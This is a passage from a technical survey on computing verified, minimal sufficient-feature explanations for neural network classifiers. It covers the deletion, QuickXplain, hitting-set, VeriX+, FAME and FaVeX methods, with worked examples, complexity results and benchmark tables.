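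For images, nobody can write down constraints that separate photographs from noise. Amir and colleagues consider using a second model instead, a detector that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. The condition C(x) becomes "the detector outputs 1 for x". How much harder this makes explanation depends on the model.

For decision diagrams, which are slightly more general than decision trees, deciding whether changing at most k features can change the class normally takes polynomial time. If the detector is a neural network, this problem becomes NP-complete, as hard as SAT. Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP-complete for these diagrams even without a neural detector. With one, the problem moves up to the class Σ₂ᵖ, where a solver has to search for a set and also prove, for each candidate, that no exception exists.

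If the classifier is itself a neural network, restricting rules to realistic inputs does not change the complexity class. One can merge the classifier and the detector into a single network that outputs the instance's class for every input the detector rejects and the classifier's output for all others. A set of features is sufficient for the merged network exactly when it is sufficient for the original classifier on realistic inputs. However, a query about both networks has more ReLUs than a query about the classifier alone.

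The detector is the weaker point. Amir and colleagues note that detecting unrealistic inputs is difficult in theory and practice, and it can be harder than the original classification task. A solver searches all inputs, so it can find any cat image that the detector mistakes for a digit, and the rule must then fix extra pixels to exclude it. Rejecting a realistic input is a worse error, because the guarantee then doesn't cover that input and nothing in the rule indicates that it was left out.

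### Rules with a stated share of exceptions

Instead of excluding inputs, one can keep them all and accept that the rule is sometimes wrong. A probabilistic explanation is a minimal set S for which

Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) | xi = vi for every i in S) ≥ T

where T is a threshold between 0 and 1. If all inputs are equally likely, this probability is a simple fraction: of the inputs that match the instance on S, the share that get the same class.

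Suppose each input of the small network is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If x1 is 1, the answer is "yes" unless x2 and x3 are both 0, which happens a quarter of the time. So {x1} holds in 3/4 of cases, which is acceptable for T = 0.75 but not for T = 0.8. This fraction depends on the assumed distribution. If the inputs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same rule holds in about 92% of cases, because x2 and x3 are rarely both small enough to cause an exception.

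Probabilistic rules are attractive because they can be shorter than rigorous ones. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that rigorous explanations are often too long for people to use. But a satisfiability query, which can refute an ordinary rule by finding one counterexample, isn't enough to check a probabilistic rule, because that requires knowing how many counterexamples there are. For classifiers in the form of Boolean circuits, finding the smallest probabilistic rule belongs to a class of problems well beyond SAT. The 2022 paper gives practical methods for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some other families, but not for neural networks.

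Minimality also becomes harder to check. An ordinary sufficient set stays sufficient when another feature is fixed, but a probabilistic one may not. For the instance (1, 1, 0, 1), which is also a "yes", with inputs again 0 or 1, fixing x1 at 1 gives a probability of 3/4. Also fixing x3 at 0 lowers it to 1/2, because the answer then depends on x2. Fixing x2 at 1 as well raises it to 1. Because the probability can fall and then rise, a set may be too large even if no single feature can be dropped from it. Dropping two or more at once might still keep the probability high enough.

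Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, look for sets from which no single feature can be removed. Such sets may not be fully minimal, but earlier experiments on decision trees, which they cite, suggest that little is lost, since 99.8% of the sets were fully minimal. The method estimates the probabilities by approximate counting or sampling, which makes it usable on binarized neural networks. Its explanations for those networks were between one third and two thirds shorter than abductive explanations.

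That is a large reduction, but the probability in their definition gives every point of the feature space equal weight. Almost all images drawn this way are noise, so a rule that holds for 95% of them could still fail on most photographs. A high threshold is reassuring only if the distribution resembles the inputs the network will receive.

### One chosen class

An ordinary rule excludes every class other than the predicted one, even though some errors matter far more than others. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit, for example, is much worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. To exclude only one class t, the rule has to guarantee κ(x) ≠ t instead of κ(x) = κ(v). This leaves fewer possible counterexamples, so fixing fewer features may be enough. With two classes, as in the small network, the two conditions are equivalent.

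*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that instead returns features that may change. ViTaX uses the gradient to rank features by how strongly they affect the score of class t. It then looks for the longest run of features from the top of the ranking that can all change by up to ε without t's score reaching that of the predicted class. The result is a statement such as "even if these pixels change by up to ε, the network still scores 'stop' above '60 km/h'". The condition compares only those two classes, so the prediction could still change to a third.

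On MNIST, the sets had 121 pixels on average and took 12 seconds to find, while VeriX took 700 seconds. On traffic signs, they had 31 features and took 47 seconds, compared with 1,536 seconds for VeriX. Much of the speed comes from the ranking, because a binary search along it needs only a few queries.

Set sizes from ViTaX and VeriX aren't comparable, because ViTaX counts features that are free to move and VeriX counts features that have to stay fixed. Wang and colleagues also count ViTaX's small sets as an advantage over VeriX, but a rule based on the MNIST result would have to fix the other 663 or so of the 784 pixels. Fixing only the ViTaX features is not enough. When Wang and colleagues did this on traffic signs and filled in the rest from images of the target class, the network switched to that class in 30% of trials.

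### A numeric tolerance

Some networks output a number instead of a class, and requiring exactly the same number would leave hardly any feature free. Wu and colleagues therefore use a definition that allows the output to differ from the original by at most a tolerance δ.

If the output to preserve is the small network's score, its value for the instance is 0.7. Over the whole feature space, a tolerance of 0.25 gives {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, the same sets as for the class. A tolerance of 0.1 gives {x1, x2, x4} and {x1, x3, x4}, because x4 alone can lower the score by 0.2. So x4 is relevant to the exact score even though it is irrelevant to the class.

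Wu and colleagues applied this to a network that uses small greyscale images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. With ε at 5%, the explanations mostly marked the painted lines, but some also included an empty patch of tarmac at the bottom of the image. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network also has to check where the centre line is absent.

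The tolerance applies around the network's own estimate. In one image, that was 1.55 metres, although the aircraft was 1.75 metres from the line.

### A minimum confidence

A classifier can keep the same class while its confidence falls sharply. For the small network, the rule for {x1, x2} covers inputs with scores as low as 0.5, although the instance scores 0.7. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) call this lowest score the minimum confidence threshold of the explanation, and look for minimal sets that keep it at or above a level τ chosen by the user. For the opposite class, the threshold is the highest score, since in both cases it is the score closest to the decision boundary.

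With a minimum confidence of τ = 0.6, the small network needs {x1, x2, x4} or {x1, x3, x4}. These are the same sets as for a tolerance of 0.1, but only because the instance already has the highest possible score. A tolerance limits changes in both directions, while a minimum confidence lets the score rise. τ can't be higher than the instance's score, because the rule covers the instance itself.

Chagas and colleagues tested the idea on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, rather than on neural networks. They converted scores to probabilities, so 50% is the boundary between the classes. The table shows averages for positive-class instances in two datasets. The last two columns are for explanations that had to preserve at least 75% of the instance's score.

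| Dataset | Confidence for the instance | Guaranteed by ordinary explanation | Features | Guaranteed with minimum confidence | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14 features) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Spambase (57 features) | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

The ordinary explanations guaranteed little more than the class, even for very confident predictions. A stronger guarantee usually required a few more features, but between 1% and 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and class, had another explanation of the same length with a higher minimum confidence.

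The method should carry over to neural networks fairly easily. For a two-class network like the small one, the only change to the query is that the score must be below τ rather than at most 0. A MILP solver can also compute the lowest score directly.

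## Finding one minimal rule

A single query tests whether one set of features is sufficient. With m features there are 2ᵐ sets, so testing them all is possible for the small network but not for one that takes 784-pixel images. But m well-chosen queries are enough to find an abductive explanation.

### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues used the following procedure in 2018. Wu and colleagues also use it in their VeriX system and trace it to a 1991 method for finding contradictory constraints in linear programs.

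1. Fix every feature at its value in the instance. This set is always sufficient.
2. Take the next feature in a chosen order, the traversal order, and free it.
3. Ask the solver for a counterexample.
4. If none exists, leave the feature free. If the solver returns one, fix the feature again and don't come back to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

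The table shows two runs on the small network, with the whole feature space as the allowed inputs.

| Order | Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest score | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | x1 | x2, x3, x4 | −1.3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | fix x1 again |
| | x2 | x1, x3, x4 | 0.7 | none | leave x2 free |
| | x3 | x1, x4 | −0.3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | fix x3 again |
| | x4 | x1, x3 | 0.5 | none | leave x4 free |
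| 4, 3, 2, 1 | x4 | x1, x2, x3 | 0.5 | none | leave x4 free |
| | x3 | x1, x2 | 0.5 | none | leave x3 free |
| | x2 | x1 | −0.5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | fix x2 again |
| | x1 | x2 | −1.5 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | fix x1 again |

The first run ends with {x1, x3} and the second with {x1, x2}. These are the network's two abductive explanations, and which one a run finds depends only on the traversal order. The first run can free x2 because x3 is still fixed and supplies the whole contribution of x2 and x3 by itself. When the run reaches x3, x2 is already free, so x3 must stay fixed.

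One pass is enough to make the final set S minimal, even though the algorithm tests the early features while most of the others are still fixed. Suppose that feature i is in S. When the algorithm freed i, the solver found a counterexample that agrees with the instance on T, the set of other features that were still fixed. The algorithm never adds a feature to the fixed ones later, so T contains every member of S other than i. The counterexample therefore also agrees with the instance on S without i, which makes S without i insufficient. This holds for every i in S, and any smaller subset of S lacks at least one such feature, so no smaller subset is sufficient.

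S is also sufficient, because the algorithm leaves a feature free only after a proof that the remaining ones guarantee the prediction.

The proof works because an insufficient set stays insufficient when more features become free, which isn't true of probabilistic rules. The proof also requires the solver to answer every query. If the solver runs out of time, the algorithm can keep the feature being tested fixed. The rule is still valid, but it may not be minimal.

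The last "unsatisfiable" answer in each run proves that the final set is sufficient, and each feature in the set has a counterexample that shows why it was kept. In the first run, the counterexample is (0, 1, 1, 1) for x1 and (1, 0, 0, 1) for x3. The second also changes x2, so it doesn't show that x3 alone can change the class. Wu and colleagues used such counterexamples to sort the pixels in the explanation of a handwritten 1 by whether they rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2.

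The first query in a run frees one feature and fixes all the others. If it has a counterexample, every sufficient set must include that feature. Marques-Silva calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every explanation. To find out whether a loan decision could be justified without the applicant's age, one can put age first in the order. If age stays fixed, every valid rule includes it.

Finding one minimal rule takes one query per feature, though a query may take several solver calls. With ten classes, for example, VeriX checks the predicted class against each of the others. Each check can be slow. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that deciding whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a single counterexample is enough to prove a set insufficient, but there may be no short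 proof that a set is sufficient. The small network avoids this difficulty because its score never falls when an input rises. Marques-Silva lists such monotone classifiers among those for which finding one explanation takes only polynomial time.

### Freeing many features with one query

If an explanation contains 5 features out of 784, deletion uses 779 queries to free the rest one at a time. QuickXplain (Junker, 2004) can free a whole group with a single query. It finds a minimal subset for any property that a set keeps when elements are added, and sufficiency is such a property. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains the algorithm step by step and gives a full proof.

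The algorithm lists the features, splits the list in half, fixes only the front half, and queries the solver. If the front half is sufficient, the algorithm frees the entire back half at once. Otherwise, at least one feature in the back half must stay fixed, so the algorithm splits and searches that half in the same way, with the front half still fixed. After finding which features in the back half must stay, it frees the rest of that half and searches the front half. When a group is down to one feature and that feature can't be freed, it is part of the explanation.

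Given the list x1, x2, x3, x4, QuickXplain first queries with x1 and x2 fixed. They are sufficient, so it frees x3 and x4 together. The second query fixes only x1 and has the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 0), so x2 must stay fixed. The third fixes only x2 and has the counterexample (0, 1, 0, 0), so x1 must stay fixed. QuickXplain thus finds {x1, x2} with three queries, while deletion needs four.

Reversing the list removes the advantage. The front half is now {x4, x3}, which is insufficient, so the algorithm goes on to test {x4, x3, x2}, {x4, x3, x1}, {x1}, {x1, x4} and {x1, x3}. It finds {x1, x3} after six queries. On Rodler's eight-element example, the algorithm needs nine tests to find a minimal set of three, one more than deletion would need.

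Splitting therefore helps when the explanation is small compared with the number of features, since most groups then contain no feature that has to stay. Huang and Marques-Silva recommend QuickXplain for that case. QuickXplain also assumes that the empty set is insufficient. This is true over the whole feature space if the classifier isn't constant, but checking it within a small radius takes an extra query.

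A related method uses binary search to find the features that must stay, one at a time. According to *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024), which applies it to contrastive explanations, the number of queries grows in proportion to k·log m, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest explanation. For an image with 784 pixels, each binary search takes about 10 queries, so the method needs fewer queries than deletion only if fewer than about 80 pixels must stay. If 180 pixels must stay, it would need around 1,800 queries, compared with 784 for deletion.

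The published results agree with this estimate. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) points out that an earlier binary-search method, in its own experiments, always used more queries than there were features, partly because it restarted from the beginning of the list after finding each feature. The 2024 paper's search avoids these restarts.

Running time also depends on how hard each query is. Deletion begins with only one free feature, so most ReLUs are known to be active or inactive. QuickXplain's first query frees half the features, so more binary variables remain and the query may take much longer.

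### The smallest explanation

Deletion and QuickXplain both guarantee a minimal set, but not a smallest one. Take the student from the first section, whom a classifier admits to a university. If deletion frees the grades first, it ends with the other three features: work experience, a first application and the exam. If it frees the exam first, it ends with only work experience and grades. Freeing the grades is a valid step, but it rules out the shorter explanation because deletion never reverses a step.

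Ignatiev and colleagues find a smallest explanation with an algorithm based on hitting sets. The algorithm collects sets of features that can change the prediction, and every sufficient set must share a feature with each of them.

1. Start with an empty collection.
2. Compute a smallest set h that shares a feature with every set in the collection.
3. Fix the features in h and ask the solver for a counterexample.
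4. If none exists, h is a smallest explanation.
5. Otherwise, add the set of features that the counterexample changes to the collection, and return to step 2.

A short run on the small network looks like this:

| Collection | Smallest hitting set h | Counterexample | Set added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty set | (0, 1, 1, 1) | {x1} |
| {x1} | {x1} | (1, 0, 0, 1) | {x2, x3} |
| {x1}, {x2, x3} | {x1, x2} | none | – |

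No sufficient set is smaller than {x1, x2}, because every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each set in the collection, and no single feature is in all of them. The algorithm eventually stops because each new set shares no features with the current h, so that h cannot be chosen again.

This run was short because the counterexamples changed few features. The solver could also have answered the first query with (0, 0, 0, 0), which changes all four features. The collection would then contain only {x1, x2, x3, x4}, and any single feature would hit it. If the solver kept setting every free feature to 0, the algorithm would have to test all four single features before trying any pair, so it would need at least six queries. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features. Step 2 is also a hard optimisation problem, and Ignatiev and colleagues use a separate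 solver for it.

Stopping the algorithm early still gives bounds on the size of the smallest explanation. Since h is a smallest set that hits the collection, no explanation can have fewer features than h. If the algorithm has reached sets of 12 features and deletion has found an explanation with 15, the smallest explanation has between 12 and 15 features.

### Why the smallest explanation is harder

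The problem of finding a smallest explanation has two layers, which show up when it is written as a yes-or-no question with a size limit k:

∃S with |S| ≤ k, ∀x ∈ F: (xi = vi for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

The inner layer is an ordinary query about one set S, and the outer layer searches over sets. Deletion avoids the outer search because it can reduce any sufficient set to a minimal one without revisiting earlier steps.

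Problems with these two layers belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes the class as the problems that would be in NP if a helper could answer coNP questions in a single step. Here, one would guess k features and ask the helper whether they are sufficient. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP or coNP.

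That argument shows only that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is also as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ by translating a problem about logical formulas into one about networks. The formula consists of several groups of conditions and is true whenever all the conditions in at least one group hold. Given one of the groups, the formula problem is to decide whether k or fewer of its conditions are enough to make the whole formula true. Christopher Umans had proved this problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ.

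A ReLU network can compute any such formula. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". An instance also gives values to the variables outside the chosen group, and a short explanation might use those. To prevent this, Barceló and colleagues make k + 1 copies of every outside variable and require the formula to be true for each set of copies. An explanation with at most k features leaves at least one set with no fixed variables, so fixing outside variables doesn't help.

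The proof needs only a small, fixed number of layers, so the problem is also hard for shallow networks. It is easy for a network with no hidden layer, because each feature adds to the score independently of the others. One can rank the features by how much fixing them helps, then fix them from the top of the ranking until the prediction is guaranteed. This method fails for x2 and x3 in the small network, because fixing x3 helps a lot if x2 is free but not at all if x2 is fixed.

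These results describe the worst case. Marques-Silva warns against using them to judge practical performance and gives the example of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which can take exponential time but rarely does. We therefore need experiments to determine how well the methods work on real networks.

### The first experiments on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 tabular datasets, using the networks of 10 to 20 neurons from the first section. For each dataset, the program had 1,800 seconds to explain all the samples. The table gives the MILP solver's averages per explanation for five of the datasets.

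| Dataset | Features | Minimal: size | Minimal: time | Smallest: size | Smallest: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 s | 3.5 | 0.25 s |
| Glass | 9 | 7.8 | 0.15 s | 7.7 | 0.29 s |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 0.32 s | 7.9 | 5.14 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 s | 9.4 | 2.89 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 s | not finished | – |

Minimal explanations kept 60.5% of features on average, with a range from about 29% on Voting to about 87% on Glass. The search for smallest explanations ran out of time on three datasets. On the other nine, smallest explanations kept 52.6% of features and minimal explanations kept about 58%. This difference of five or six percentage points is small for a search that took almost 50 times as long on Hepatitis, and Ignatiev and colleagues also conclude that minimal explanations are the better option in practice.

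They then trained networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Finding one minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average, and the explanation kept 64% of the 784 pixels, or around 500. The SMT solvers didn't find any explanation within an hour, and no solver found a smallest explanation in that time.

These figures are a historical baseline. They show that in 2018 deletion worked on images only for tiny networks. A rule that fixes 500 pixels is also of little use to a reader.

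### Choosing the traversal order

A smallest explanation is usually impractical to find, so the main practical way to influence the result is to choose the traversal order. Deletion can produce any abductive explanation if it tries the features outside that explanation first, because it can free all of them and then can't free any of the remaining ones.

Ignatiev and colleagues first went through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right. For both the digit 1 and the digit 3, the algorithm freed the top of the image and kept the bottom fixed. The early pixels are easy to free because hundreds of fixed pixels further down still guarantee the class. Once the top is free, the guarantee has to come from the bottom. The order alone could produce this pattern, so the result doesn't show that the network ignores the top of the digit.

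Ignatiev and colleagues also tried freeing the pixels furthest from the centre first, and freeing dark pixels before light ones. Each order gave different explanations with the same guarantee. None of the explanations for the digit 1 followed its shape exactly. A 1 often fits inside the area a 3 covers, so the rule has to fix some background pixels to exclude a 3.

These orders depend on what a person expects to matter in an image. Wu and colleagues take the order from the network instead. VeriX changes one feature at a time and records how much the network's confidence in the predicted class falls:

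sensitivity(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the confidence and x′ is the instance with feature i changed. For traffic signs, VeriX sets the pixel to 0. For MNIST, where most background pixels are already 0, it inverts the pixel's brightness. It then tries to free the features in order from least to most sensitive, which is meant to remove many of them from the rule before reaching those that must stay. Computing the sensitivities takes one run of the network per feature and no solver calls.

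The table gives average explanation sizes and times, with a random order for comparison. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 10 neurons and distinguished all ten digits.

| Data | Radius | Sensitivity order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 294.2 pixels, 157 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.5% | 357.0 pixels, 854 s | 383.5 pixels, 814 s |

On MNIST, the sensitivity order made explanations 39% shorter but took 11% longer to compute them. On traffic signs, explanations were only 7% shorter. Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation than the random orders. This is good evidence that ordering by sensitivity works better than ordering at random. Nobody has computed the smallest possible explanations for these images, so we don't know how close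 180.6 pixels is to the minimum.

The order accounts for less than half of the drop from about 500 pixels in the 2018 experiments to 181, since even a random order gave 294. VeriX's rules also cover only inputs within a radius of 5%, while the earlier ones cover every possible image, and the networks and tasks were different.

Sensitivity can also misrank features, as it does in the small network. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, and setting x4 to 0 lowers it by 0.2. Setting only x2 or only x3 to 0 doesn't change it. The order is therefore x2, x3, x4, x1, which puts x4 after x2 and x3 even though every explanation needs x2 or x3 and none needs x4. Because the solver checks every step, a poor order can make an explanation longer than necessary but can't make it invalid. Deletion still returns a correct answer here, {x1, x3}.

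A long minimal explanation has exactly the same guarantee as a short one. Shorter rules are easier to read and usually cover more inputs, which are good reasons to prefer them, but they don't describe the network more accurately. Wu and colleagues nevertheless suggest using an explanation's size as a rough measure of how trustworthy it is, because the shorter explanations in their experiments also looked more sensible.

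## Finding rules for larger networks

Deletion needs one query per feature, and even a single query may be too hard to solve if the network has thousands of ReLUs. Researchers have found ways to speed up the queries and to use fewer of them, and some have designed networks that are easier to explain.

### Checks that can answer "unknown"

A complete verifier always ends in a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", but is usually much faster. The interval bounds used earlier to simplify MILP queries are incomplete because they can prove a guarantee but can't refute one.

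Deletion can treat "unknown" like a timeout and keep the feature fixed, so the rule stays valid but may be longer than necessary.

This happens in the small network with the order x4, x3, x2, x1 and the whole feature space as the allowed inputs. As calculated earlier, interval bounds prove the "yes" when only x4 is free but not when x3 is free as well, so x4 stays free and x3 stays fixed. x2 stays fixed for the same reason. x1 stays fixed because freeing it can actually change the class. The run ends with {x1, x2, x3}, which is sufficient but not minimal, because either x2 or x3 could be removed.

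Linear bounds are tighter because they enclose each unit's output between two linear functions of the inputs instead of two numbers, which preserves information about the inputs that units share. With x3 and x4 free, the first ReLU receives 1 + x3 and the second receives x3. Neither value can be negative, so both pass through unchanged. The x3 terms then cancel in the score, so the lowest score is 0.5 and x3 stays free. The run ends with {x1, x2}, which is minimal.

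Linear bounds are exact here only because both ReLUs are always on. If a ReLU's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, a common upper bound is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). When x2 and x3 are both free, the second ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, and the line is (x2 + x3)/2. At x2 + x3 = 1, the bound is 0.5, while the true output is 0. These gaps add up from layer to layer and grow as more features become free.

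In Wu and colleagues' VeriX experiments on MNIST, explanations averaged 330.8 pixels with incomplete checks, 83% more than the 180.6 with complete checks.

### Freeing features in batches

VeriX+ keeps the complete checks but needs fewer of them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the one-by-one pass with the binary search without restarts that the previous section mentioned:

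1. Split the ordered list of features in half and check whether the front half can be free together with everything already free.
2. If it can, free the whole half and check the back half in the same way.
3. If a half fails the check, split it again and repeat. A single feature that fails stays fixed.

The search returns the same rule as deletion when both process the features in the same order. It needs only two checks if every feature can be free, but up to about one and a half times as many checks as deletion if every feature has to stay.

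VeriX+ also tries to free pixels in a different order from VeriX. VeriX ranks pixels by the effect of deleting or inverting them, although the rule only has to cover changes of up to ε. VeriX+ instead lets one pixel at a time change by up to ε, computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. Finally, each check compares the predicted class with the most likely alternatives first, because one counterexample ends the check.

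| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 pixels, 92 s | 179.5 pixels, 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 pixels, 439 s | 100.8 pixels, 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 pixels, 615 s | 333.6 pixels, 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 pixels, 1,898 s | 355.8 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 pixels, 438 s | 465.8 pixels, 239 s |
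| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 pixels, 1,617 s | 553.5 pixels, 371 s |

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the others. On the convolutional MNIST network, almost all of the time saved came from the binary search. On traffic signs, the new order also saved a lot of time, and it accounts for the whole reduction in size. A version with QuickXplain in place of binary search took longer and, with the new order, saved less than one pixel on average.

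### Explaining a smaller network first

Another way to speed up checks is to run them on a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) does this with abstraction and refinement, a technique from program verification. The smaller network has to be conservative, meaning that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If it is too conservative to give a good rule, refinement restores some of the detail and the search continues.

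The small network can show how this works. The two ReLU terms together are never less than (x2 + x3)/2, so we can replace them with that expression and get a network with no hidden units:

smaller score = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 + 0.2·x4 − 2.5

With x1, x2 and x4 fixed, this score is at least 0.2, so {x1, x2, x4} is sufficient for both networks. If x4 is not fixed, the score can fall to exactly 0, which counts as a "no", so x4 has to stay for now. Restoring the two ReLUs raises that minimum to 0.5, so x4 can be dropped. The slower check on the full network is needed only for features that couldn't be dropped using the simplified network.

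### Certifying many features from one set of bounds

Features can be tested separately, in parallel, but it isn't valid to free all those that pass. In the small network, freeing x2 or x3 alone can't change the class, but freeing both can. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that it is safe to fix all the features that fail at once. If freeing a feature on top of the current free ones gives a counterexample, that feature has to stay fixed however many others are freed later.

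FAME, which stands for "formal abstract minimal explanation", frees features together by adding up their effects. It computes linear bounds for the network once and uses them to get, for every rival class i, a linear upper bound on how far class i's score can exceed the predicted class's. For a set A of features to free, the batch certificate is

Φ(A) = max over i of (bᵢ + Σ dᵢⱼ for every j in A)

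Here bᵢ is the value of the bound at the instance, and it is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead. The term dᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can raise the bound by moving within its range. If Φ(A) is at most 0, no rival can overtake the predicted class, and all of A can be free. The sum covers every combination of changes because feature effects add up in a linear function. If some bᵢ is already positive, the bounds are too loose to free any feature.

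Choosing the largest possible A is a knapsack problem. Each feature has a cost dᵢⱼ for every rival class, and each class has a capacity of −bᵢ. With two classes, taking the cheapest features first is optimal. With more classes the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It divides each cost by the class's capacity, looks at the worst result for each feature, and takes the feature whose worst result is lowest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features and two rivals:

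| Feature | Cost for class 1 (capacity 10) | Cost for class 2 (capacity 20) | Worst share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The greedy rule takes feature 3 and then feature 1, which uses 5 of 10 and 11 of 20. Feature 2 stays fixed because it would bring class 1 to 12, above its limit of 10.

#### The certificate on the small network

If all four inputs can move between 0 and 1, the linear bound on how far "no" is ahead of "yes" is

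2.5 − 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x3 − 0.2·x4

This is the smaller score from before with the sign reversed. At the instance it is −0.7, so the capacity is 0.7. Freeing x1 uses 2 units of capacity, freeing x2 or x3 uses 0.5 each, and freeing x4 uses 0.2. The greedy rule frees x4 first. Freeing x2 as well would use up the capacity exactly, which isn't allowed because a score of 0 means "no" in this network. The round therefore ends with only x4 free.

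The cost of 0.5 for x2 is too high because the bounds allow x2 and x3 to fall together. FAME therefore recomputes the bounds, assuming that at most m further features move at the same time. With m = 1, the sum x2 + x3 can't fall below 1, so both ReLUs are always on and the cost of x2 drops to 0. FAME can now free x2, which leaves the minimal explanation {x1, x3}.

The cost of x3 is also 0 under this assumption, but freeing it too would be wrong, because the new bounds don't cover two features changing at once. The limit m must therefore apply to the batch as well. The paper's pseudocode tests the batch size before adding a feature instead of after, so, taken literally, it would add x3 to the batch.

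FAME tries every m, keeps the largest batch, and repeats until it can free no more features this way. It then tests the remaining features one at a time with linear bounds. The result is minimal only relative to those bounds. An optional last phase uses adversarial attacks (fast searches for counterexamples) to find features that must stay, then runs VeriX+ with complete checks on the rest.

#### Results

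Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four of the networks from the VeriX+ paper. The sizes they report for VeriX+ differ from those in that paper, so the numbers in this table are comparable only with each other.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME without the last phase | FAME with the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1 pixels, 8.8 s | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
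| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1 pixels, 5.6 s | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 5.3 s | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 7.4 s | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

On the fully connected MNIST network, FAME's final explanation is 20% smaller than that of VeriX+ and takes almost the same time to compute. On the convolutional MNIST network, it is 29% smaller and takes 40% less time. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it is 5% smaller and takes 25% less time.

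Although the paper says that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations, the fully connected traffic-sign network is the exception. FAME was six times as fast on this network, but its final explanation is 6% larger. Neither result is necessarily wrong, since minimal explanations of the same prediction can differ in size.

A single greedy round on this network left 243 pixels fixed, but 333 were fixed after all the refinement, even though refinement should only free more pixels. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

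The last phase removed fewer than nine pixels on average from any network's explanations, and almost none for three of the four networks. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it ran for about 130 seconds without removing anything. Linear bounds alone were enough here for someone who wants a valid rule and doesn't need proof that it is minimal. In a single round, the greedy rule did nearly as well as an exact knapsack solver, keeping at most nine more pixels on average, and was at least nine times as fast.

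The largest network tested was ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional and two linear layers. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. One greedy round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels because the bounds were loose at that depth. Repeated refinement freed 476, which took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The paper reports only 241 free pixels for the full pipeline, again without an explanation, so the rules kept either 548 or 783 pixels fixed, or some number in between, depending on which figure is used. The radius was also small, at 2/255, or about 0.8% of a pixel's range.

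### Reusing earlier work

Consecutive queries in a deletion run differ by only one feature, but the methods so far solve each of them from scratch. FaVeX, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) introduced in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, carries information over from one query to the next.

Its verifier starts with linear bounds. If they are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU that could be either on or off, splits the query into those two cases and computes bounds for each. It keeps splitting until every case has a proof, it finds a counterexample, or it reaches a time limit. This method, called branch and bound, is complete in principle, but the time limit makes it incomplete in practice. FaVeX makes three changes to the overall search:

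- **Saved splits:** FaVeX stores the cases that one query ended with and starts the next query from them.
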